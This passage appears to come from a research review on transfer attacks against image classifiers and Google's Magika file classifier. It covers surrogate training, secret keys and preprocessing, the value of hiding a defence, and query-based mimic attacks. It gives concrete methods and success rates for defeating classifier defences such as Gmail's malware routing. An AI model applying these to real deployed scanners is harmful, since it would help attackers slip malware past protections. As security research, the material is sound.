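Choosing a second training method over a second architecture improved success by 39 and 36 points against the two adversarially trained groups. It also helped slightly against ordinary transformer-like targets, where ViT-B might seem the better choice. ViT-B did better on two targets that closely resemble it, by 3.1 points on DeiT-S and 0.9 on ViT-S. The budget was four times the usual one for ImageNet, which probably exaggerates the differences on robust targets, but the effect isn't limited to large budgets. In the 2017 experiment by Mądry and colleagues, which used the budget their CIFAR-10 target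 had trained against, an attacker who didn't know about the adversarial training lost 21.8 points.

Even with the right surrogates, an attack can do poorly if it uses them badly. At 4/255, Zheng and colleagues gave the same five starting models to SIA, an attack that transforms different parts of the picture separately. SIA beat DRAP on ordinary targets, with success rates of 82.9% against convolutional networks and 49.2% against transformer-like ones. Against adversarially trained transformer-like targets, its success rate was 12.8%, lower than DRAP's after every surrogate of that type was removed.

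More surprisingly, Richards and colleagues found that adversarial training could make targets less accurate under transfer attack, by up to 5.9 points, especially when the surrogate and target shared few classes. They suggest the defence had overfitted to the classes and data the target was trained on. But they had adversarially trained the surrogates too, which makes surrogates much better at fooling robust targets. Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images. The experiment therefore doesn't show how adversarial training affects a target when the attacker's surrogate stays the same.

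### When an exact copy is not the best surrogate

Miller and Vosoughi found that an attacker with the training function can do much better by stopping training early than by reproducing the defender's training as closely as possible. They trained CIFAR-10 surrogates for 90 epochs, saved the weights after each one, and attacked five targets trained for 350 epochs with the same public code. Another group had trained four of the targets, and they trained the fifth, a MobileNetV2, themselves. The table shows the targets' accuracy under a momentum attack from a ResNet-18 surrogate, with a budget of 0.05.

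| Target | Fully trained surrogate | Surrogate stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15.63% | 2.23% |
| SENet-18 | 16.00% | 2.23% |
| DenseNet-121 | 15.87% | 2.24% |
| MobileNetV2 | 18.76% | 2.74% |
| GoogLeNet | 26.64% | 5.62% |

Developers usually choose the model with the lowest loss on held-out images, which here was the fully trained surrogate. Training it for longer would not have helped, because a ResNet-18 trained for the full 350 epochs was a slightly worse surrogate. In another test, the researchers trained two ResNet-18s by the same procedure and used one to craft attacks on the other, at many stages of training. Surrogates from roughly epochs 20 to 40 worked best against almost every stage of the target, so matching the target's stage was not the best choice.

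On ImageNet, stopping the surrogate's training early cut the targets' average remaining accuracy from 8.2% to 4.5% when the surrogate had the target's architecture, and from 20.8% to 15.5% when it didn't. An attacker who knew the architecture therefore kept most of their advantage. The SENet-18 target is the most relevant case, because the researchers trained it with the same procedure as the surrogates. Its accuracy fell to 5.63% under attacks made on a fully trained copy and to 2.53% when the copy's training was stopped early. A white-box attack could have lowered that second figure by at most about 2.5 points.

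Miller and Vosoughi offer two reasons why attacks made on an undertrained network transfer better. Its gradients point in a direction that many other networks share, and its loss is smoother, so the attack is less likely to stop at a peak that exists only on the surrogate. They measured smoothness by how fast the gradient changes as the image changes. For every architecture, the surrogate that transferred best was smoother than the fully trained one. Momentum, which helps an attack escape minor peaks, also helped less on smoother surrogates. The correlation between roughness and the benefit from momentum averaged 0.86.

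Gradient similarity alone can't explain the result. In many pairs of networks, attacks from the surrogate became weaker late in training even though its gradients stayed about as similar to the target's as before. A statistical model that combined gradient similarity, smoothness and the surrogate's architecture accounted for 68% of the variation in the targets' accuracy under attack.

Stopping the surrogate's training early doesn't always help. It brought no benefit when both surrogate and target were adversarially trained ResNet-18s. On ImageNet, MobileNetV2 surrogates generally did no better when stopped early, and MobileNetV2 was the only architecture whose loss didn't reach its smoothest point midway through training. The effect was weaker with Adam, a common optimiser that sets a separate step size for each weight. The effect also depended on the learning rate. Transfer improved after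 the rate dropped and then worsened as training continued, so an attacker can't simply copy the best epoch from another training run.

Later work supports the smoothness explanation, with similar limits. LGV's high learning rate also produced smoother surrogates and far better transfer. But smoothness seems to help mainly against undefended models. When Zheng and colleagues removed the part of DRAP that favours wide regions of high loss, success fell by 2.5 points on ordinary convolutional targets and 6.3 on ordinary transformer-like ones, but by less than one point on either group of adversarially trained targets.

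The training function remains just as useful to an attacker, who can run it unchanged, stop early, save several sets of weights, or raise the learning rate. The attacker can test these options on held-out copies of the target and choose the best. Miller and Vosoughi found that, for every attack but one, the same stopping point was best against all their targets, so a choice made on such copies should carry over well. An attack on an exact retrained copy therefore shows the least that an attacker can gain from the training function, and a well-prepared attacker may do considerably better.

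Attacks on undefended targets lost the most success when the attacker had the wrong kind of architecture, or used a standard attack with very little data. For adversarially trained targets, the most valuable thing to know is that the defender used adversarial training at all. The table gives success rates over all pictures, with budgets where available. The rows can't be ranked exactly because the targets, budgets and attacks differ.

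| What the attacker lacked or changed | Study | Benchmark | Budget | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All but 1,000 pictures, with the same PGD attack | Sun and colleagues | ImageNet | – | 85.8% to 49.7% (−36.1 points) |
| All but 1,000 pictures, with the best attack for each attacker | Sun and colleagues | ImageNet | – | 90.3% to 82.6% (−7.6 points) |
| The target's architecture | Miller and Vosoughi | ImageNet | 0.05 | 91.8% to 79.2% (−12.5 points) |
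| Ordinary convolutional surrogates, against targets of that type | Zheng and colleagues | ImageNet | 4/255 | 80.3% to 47.8% (−32.5 points) |
| A robust surrogate, replaced by ViT-B, against robust convolutional targets | Zheng and colleagues | ImageNet | 16/255 | 66.7% to 27.7% (−39.0 points) |
| Knowledge that the target was adversarially trained | Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 35.8% to 14.0% (−21.8 points) |
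| Nothing, but stopped the surrogate's training early | Miller and Vosoughi | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 84.4% to 97.8% (+13.4 points) |

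## Keeping part of the training secret

A defender who keeps the weights private can also hide the seed, the architecture, the preprocessing (whatever the system does to an input before it reaches the network), or the fact that the model has a defence at all. The seed is the easiest to hide. Each secret forces the attacker to guess, and its value depends on how much a wrong guess weakens the attack and how easily the attacker can cover all the possibilities.

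The most thorough test used computer files rather than pictures. Google's Magika is a neural network that identifies a file's type, and Gmail uses it to choose which malware scanner should check an attachment. Google had published Magika's weights and Gmail was running the same ones, so anyone could mount a white-box attack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) measured how much safer a private version would be. Their attacker knows the architecture and the whole training algorithm, except its randomness and any secrets, and has the training code and files similar to the training data. The attacker is limited by the number of bytes it may change. They ran every experiment on the same 1,130 files, ten from each of 113 types.

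### A file classifier with secrets

When the defender hid only the weights and the seed, attacks built on one retrained copy fooled the target 35% of the time with ten bytes changed, compared with 90% for white-box attacks built on the real weights. The paper also reports 90% for white-box attacks that changed only five bytes, so the gap at ten bytes may be slightly more than 55 points.

That is about four times the gap Mądry and colleagues found on their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, although Magika had no defence. The tight budget is a likely reason, as the linear example suggests, because ten bytes is not much more than a white-box attack on Magika needs.

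The protection shrank as the attacker trained more copies and attacked them together. Even one additional copy helped noticeably, and with many copies the success rate approached that of the white-box attack. Keeping the seed secret therefore does little more than make this attacker run some extra training.

Hiding the architecture as well made a single surrogate less effective. Nasr and colleagues then trained surrogates that differed in number of layers and other design choices, and attacking them together recovered some of the lost effectiveness.

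Secret preprocessing was harder to overcome. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, from the beginning, middle and end. The defender shifted these three positions by an amount the attacker didn't know, which sharply reduced transfer from a single surrogate. But the attacker could raise success above 90% by training surrogates with many different shifts and combining up to 4,096 of them in an ensemble. An attacker who could also send test files to the target and see its outputs narrowed down the likely positions and needed fewer surrogates.

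Nasr and colleagues also tried adversarial training. It helped against small changes, but attacks that changed more bytes than the training covered succeeded almost every time. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when they trained against ten-byte changes, and to below 90% with fifteen-byte changes. Another defence adjusts the public model so that its gradients point in different directions from the private model's. Attackers overcame this by making more models with the same adjustment.

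The defence Google deployed in Gmail uses a secret key. The system scrambles each file with a greatly weakened form of a standard encryption method, and the network learns to classify the scrambled files. An attacker who knows the method still has to guess the key, and there are far too many keys to train a surrogate for each one. Nasr and colleagues trained 512 surrogates with different keys and seeds and attacked them all together. With 50 bytes changed, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time. Some of those successes may not be due to transfer, since changing many bytes at random also causes misclassifications.

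The key hides the network's weaknesses without removing them. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access to the system could still succeed. Changing the key after a leak would presumably require another training run, because the network was trained on files scrambled with the old one.

### What carries over to images

The percentages don't carry over to image classifiers, because a limit on the number of changed bytes is very different from a limit of 8/255 on the change to each colour value, and file types are much easier to tell apart than breeds of dog. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the scrambling reduces accuracy so little because different file types have such different patterns, and they say it is unclear whether the defence would work on harder tasks. Even on files, stronger scrambling reduced accuracy significantly. Image classifiers also depend on relations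 between neighbouring pixels, which scrambling can destroy.

Researchers, including Taran and colleagues, have nevertheless built similar defences for images. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes another, which transforms a picture block by block with a secret key, and reports that it held up against attackers who trained a substitute model with their own key. However, the defence's developers designed those attacks, and outsiders have often found stronger ones.

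MagNet is a defence that puts autoencoders in front of an image classifier, some to reject suspicious pictures and others to clean up the rest. Its developers claimed it was secure against an attacker who knows the classifier's weights and how the defence works, but not the autoencoders' weights. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) trained 32 autoencoders of their own, found image changes that worked against all of them, and tested the altered images on a MagNet defence with different autoencoders. Their targeted attack succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10.

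The attack could change a picture by any amount, so the size of the changes is more informative than the success rate. On CIFAR-10, the average Euclidean distance from the original picture was 0.45 with MagNet and 0.30 without it. Hiding the autoencoders' weights therefore forced the attacker to make somewhat larger changes, but they were still very small.

Like the secret positions in Magika, the resizing and compression that image services apply before classification can be unknown to the attacker. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) found that query-based attacks were up to seven times less effective when the attacker ignored a single preprocessor. A 2023 poster by the same researchers describes how to identify a service's preprocessors through queries, so that the attack can allow for them. Because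 these were query-based attacks, the factor of seven doesn't show how much hidden preprocessing would reduce transfer.

Secrecy helps most against attackers who can't train a surrogate model. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a defence against such attackers, who can download any public model but don't have the target's weights or training set. The defender trains the target on pictures altered to fool three or four public models. The researchers tested this defence with 264 attacks, one for each combination of 24 public models and 11 attack methods.

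| Model | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, strongest transfer attack | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained model of the same architecture | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef kept nearly all of the undefended model's ordinary accuracy and resisted these attacks far better than adversarial training did. But a white-box PGD attack with enough steps reduced its accuracy to 0%, so almost all of its apparent robustness depends on the attacker not having white-box access. The researchers concede that a well-funded attacker could train a private surrogate and might get past the defence. An attacker who knew the defence could train that surrogate with PubDef's own procedure. The same approach badly weakened Yu and colleagues' learned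 trigger.

### Adding randomness to training

If a secret seed protects a model only because retrained copies differ, a defender could try to make them differ more. In the linear example, this means increasing the seed noise, which lowers the limit on how well an attacker can do with any number of copies. Ge and colleagues proposed a defence partly for this purpose, and a stricter way of testing such defences.

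They argue that a defence should withstand attackers who know the training process, a setting they call translucent-box. Testing it only with attacks that ignore the defence is weak evidence of its security, because a real attacker can adapt. They reason that if a defence does better against translucent-box attackers than against white-box ones, the extra protection must come from randomness in training, since the attacker knows everything else. An attacker can reduce that protection by training several surrogates, so a test with only one makes the defence look stronger than it is.

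Their test therefore uses sixteen models for each defence. The attacker looks for a change to a picture that fools eight of them at once, and keeps it only if it also fools at least five of seven others. The remaining model is the target, and the researchers rotate that role among the eight models not used to create the change. For changes of the same size, attacking eight models together transferred much better than attacking one, and the examples that passed the check transferred better still. The success rate for those examples leaves out the ones the attacker discarded, so it isn't comparable with a rate over all pictures.

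The proposed defence, Random Spiking, adds noise inside the network during training. After the first convolutional layer, it replaces some randomly chosen values with random numbers between the smallest and largest values in that layer. Dropout, a common technique, is similar but sets the chosen values to zero. Random Spiking makes the network learn to classify pictures even when some of its early values are wrong, and the errors differ in each training run. When classifying a picture, the defender can run the network ten times with new noise each time and average the answers.

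The table gives results for CIFAR-10. Each distance is the average Euclidean size of the change that a targeted white-box attack needed to fool either one model or eight models trained in the same way. The last column is the eight-model distance divided by the one-model distance.

| Training method | Ordinary error | To fool one model | To fool eight models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.38% | 0.17 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
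| Dropout | 4.46% | 0.17 | 0.26 | 1.5 |
| Dropout and adversarial training | 4.71% | 0.18 | 0.29 | 1.6 |
| Random Spiking | 5.59% | 0.32 | 0.49 | 1.5 |
| Random Spiking and adversarial training | 6.20% | 0.39 | 0.64 | 1.6 |

Random Spiking nearly doubled the change needed to fool eight models, from 0.25 to 0.49, and lowered ordinary accuracy by about one point. It also nearly doubled the change needed to fool one model. If the added randomness had made the copies much less alike, the change needed to fool all eight would have risen relative to the change needed to fool one. That ratio hardly moved on CIFAR-10, rose from about 1.2 to 1.3 on MNIST, and fell slightly on Fashion-MNIST. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from making each model harder to attack, which doesn't depend on secrecy.

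The noise may have only masked the gradient. Ge and colleagues partly checked this by adding random noise to 1,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. At a Euclidean distance of 2.5, models with Random Spiking kept 83% of their original predictions, or 87.9% if they also had adversarial training, while models without Random Spiking kept at most 70%. This suggests that the models with Random Spiking were more stable, although random noise is a much weaker test than a well-designed attack.

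In the transfer tests, Random Spiking with adversarial training resisted attacks best on all three datasets, and clearly better than dropout with adversarial training. The surrogates were trained on random halves of the training set, so different data as well as different seeds could have made transfer harder.

### Hiding whether the target has a defence

A company might publish its architecture and dataset but not say whether it trained the model to resist attacks. Fenaux and colleagues measured how much keeping this secret protects the model. They ran nine attacks with 181 models, 18 of which served as surrogates. The attacks included LGV, BIA, SSAH and AutoAttack, which they ran on a surrogate. On CIFAR-10, they used four undefended and three defended surrogates to attack the 12 undefended and 66 defended targets.

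The table shows the targets' average error over all pictures and all nine attacks. The defended surrogate is the one with median robustness.

| Dataset | Target | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet | Defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% |

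Attackers did better when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. A mismatch reduced success most against undefended targets, where using a defended surrogate lowered it by about 51 points on CIFAR-10. Against defended targets, the better attacks gained more from matching than the average attack did. The strongest attack, a refinement of the momentum attack called VNI-FGSM, raised the error of defended CIFAR-10 targets by 17.2 points with a defended surrogate, compared with 3.4 points with an undefended one.

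The defended surrogate's degree of robustness mattered much less. Fenaux and colleagues picked ten defended CIFAR-10 models, from the weakest to the strongest, and found no strong correlation between a surrogate's robustness and how well its attacks transferred. LGV was an exception to the matching rule. Starting from the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, it still fooled undefended targets 95.5% of the time. The researchers suggest that LGV's extra training at a high learning rate removes the surrogate's robustness, in effect making it undefended.

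To work out the value of secrecy, they treat the choice as a game. The defender picks a defended or an undefended model, the attacker picks a defended or an undefended surrogate, and the attacker's payoff is the target's error rate. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the payoffs are:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

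If the defender has to reveal the choice, a defended model is better. The attacker replies with a defended surrogate and gets 36.41%. If the choice stays secret, the defender can do slightly better by picking at random. Using an undefended model with probability q gives the attacker the same payoff from either surrogate when

58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

The solution is q = 21.5%, and the attacker then gets 36.07%. Secrecy has saved the defender 0.34 points.

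Across the nine attacks and two datasets, the defender lost between 0 and 1.04 points by revealing the choice. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the defender lost nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can harm security even when the defender reveals only whether the model has a defence. The direction of the effect is clear enough, but the losses are very small.

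They also report a much larger gain, 12.58 points on CIFAR-10, for an attacker who can use defended surrogates over one who always uses undefended ones. This is a good reason to distrust older tests that used only undefended surrogates, but it doesn't measure the value of secrecy, because an attacker can guess that the target might be defended without being told.

Even the small figures may be too high, because the attacker in this game must choose one kind of surrogate. Zheng and colleagues found that an ensemble containing both kinds works well against both kinds of target, so an attacker who uses such an ensemble has less to gain from knowing the defender's choice.

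The defender in the public version of the game must also commit to one option. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can announce the probabilities of a random choice without losing anything, as long as the result stays secret. The ImageNet defender could publish the policy "undefended 21.5% of the time" and still hold the attacker to 36.07%. In this game, the defender therefore has a reason to hide the outcome of the draw but not the policy, which is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle.

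Few defenders would want that policy anyway, because it would save 0.34 points on average but sometimes require them to deploy a model with no defence. An attacker could easily defeat that model after a lucky guess or a leak of the weights.

### Secrecy against public scrutiny

Disclosure helps attackers immediately, but it also brings the outside scrutiny that Hall and colleagues value. Fenaux and colleagues' game measures only the immediate benefit to attackers, because its payoffs are fixed and it has no later round in which somebody studies the defence and the defender improves it.

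MagNet and Magika are examples of the second effect. Carlini and Wagner used code that MagNet's developers had published to show that the claim of security was wrong. Magika's developers had said openly that the model wasn't built to resist attacks and had invited people to look for adversarial examples. Nasr and colleagues did so with Gmail's permission, and Google had a new defence in place before the results were published.

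Magika also shows the risk of running published weights in production. Until Google changed the model, anyone could download the exact weights Gmail used and attack them directly. If Gmail had run a privately retrained model instead, attackers would have had to train surrogates, and outsiders could still have studied the public model just as well. The later arrangement is similar, in that the researchers released the code for the defence while Google keeps the production key and weights private.

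No study has measured both effects on the same system, so nobody knows exactly how they balance. The case for keeping the weights secret is strong, since publishing them gives every attacker a white-box attack, but the case for keeping the general method secret is much weaker. Knowing that a model had a defence gained attackers about a point at most in the game, whereas the flaw in MagNet undermined the whole defence. Publishing the complete training procedure would help an attacker more than the game suggests, especially against an adversarially trained target, but a determined attacker may discover much of it anyway.

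### What queries give away

A service reveals something about its training with every query it answers. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin et al., 2017) trained 10,000 digit classifiers with different architectures, optimisers and training data, then trained another network to infer twelve such properties from a classifier's answers to 100 images.

When the classifier returned probabilities, the guesses were right 73.4% of the time on average, compared with 34.9% by chance. The network identified which of three optimisers had been used 71.8% of the time. Returning only the top label reduced average accuracy to 39.5%, barely better than chance, although images designed to expose one property at a time raised it to 52.7%. The classifiers were small, and the hidden ones came from the same collection as those used to train the network, so the properties of a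 large commercial model would be harder to infer. Oh and colleagues also found that the recovered information made adversarial examples more effective.

Other attackers imitate the target's behaviour instead. The attack in Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues' *Model Mimic Attack* (2024) requires no knowledge of the target's architecture or training. The attacker sends some pictures to the target, trains a small student network to reproduce the target's probabilities, and runs a white-box attack on the student. If the altered picture doesn't fool the target, the attacker adds it and the target's answer to the student's training data and tries again.

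Lukyanov and colleagues prove that this eventually produces a picture that fools the target, under the following assumptions:

- The target returns probabilities, not just labels.
- Every new student closely matches the target on all the pictures queried so far.
- The difference between student and target changes at a limited rate near the original picture, with one limit that holds for every student.
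- The white-box attack always finds an altered picture within the budget that fools the current student.

All the altered pictures lie within a limited distance of the original, so an endless series of them must eventually include some that are very close together. When a new picture is that close to an earlier one, the student has already learned the target's answer for the earlier one. The difference between the two networks can't change much over such a short distance, so they must nearly agree on the new picture too. The student misclassifies the new picture, and if it does so by a large enough margin, the target misclassifies it too.

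The theorem gives no limit on the number of rounds. It also doesn't show that every target can be fooled. If no change within the budget fools the target, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail, most obviously the assumption that every student remains vulnerable.

The attack can succeed with few queries. Against an undefended ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, it needed an average of 32.8 queries to find the first successful adversarial image with a small student network, and 530 with a ResNet-18 student. The perturbation budget was 0.05, or about 13/255, and the target was a weak classifier, with only 82% accuracy on unmodified images. The averages exclude failed attacks, so they don't show how often an attacker limited to 33 queries would succeed.

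A defender can respond by limiting queries, returning only labels, or adding noise. The theorem doesn't cover targets that return only labels, but other attacks that need only labels still work. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues tested PubDef with random noise added to the input. An attack with 1,000 queries cut the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 8.8% without noise, but only to 79.8% with it. The noise also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 96.1% to 88.9%, which removed most of PubDef's advantage over adversarial training.
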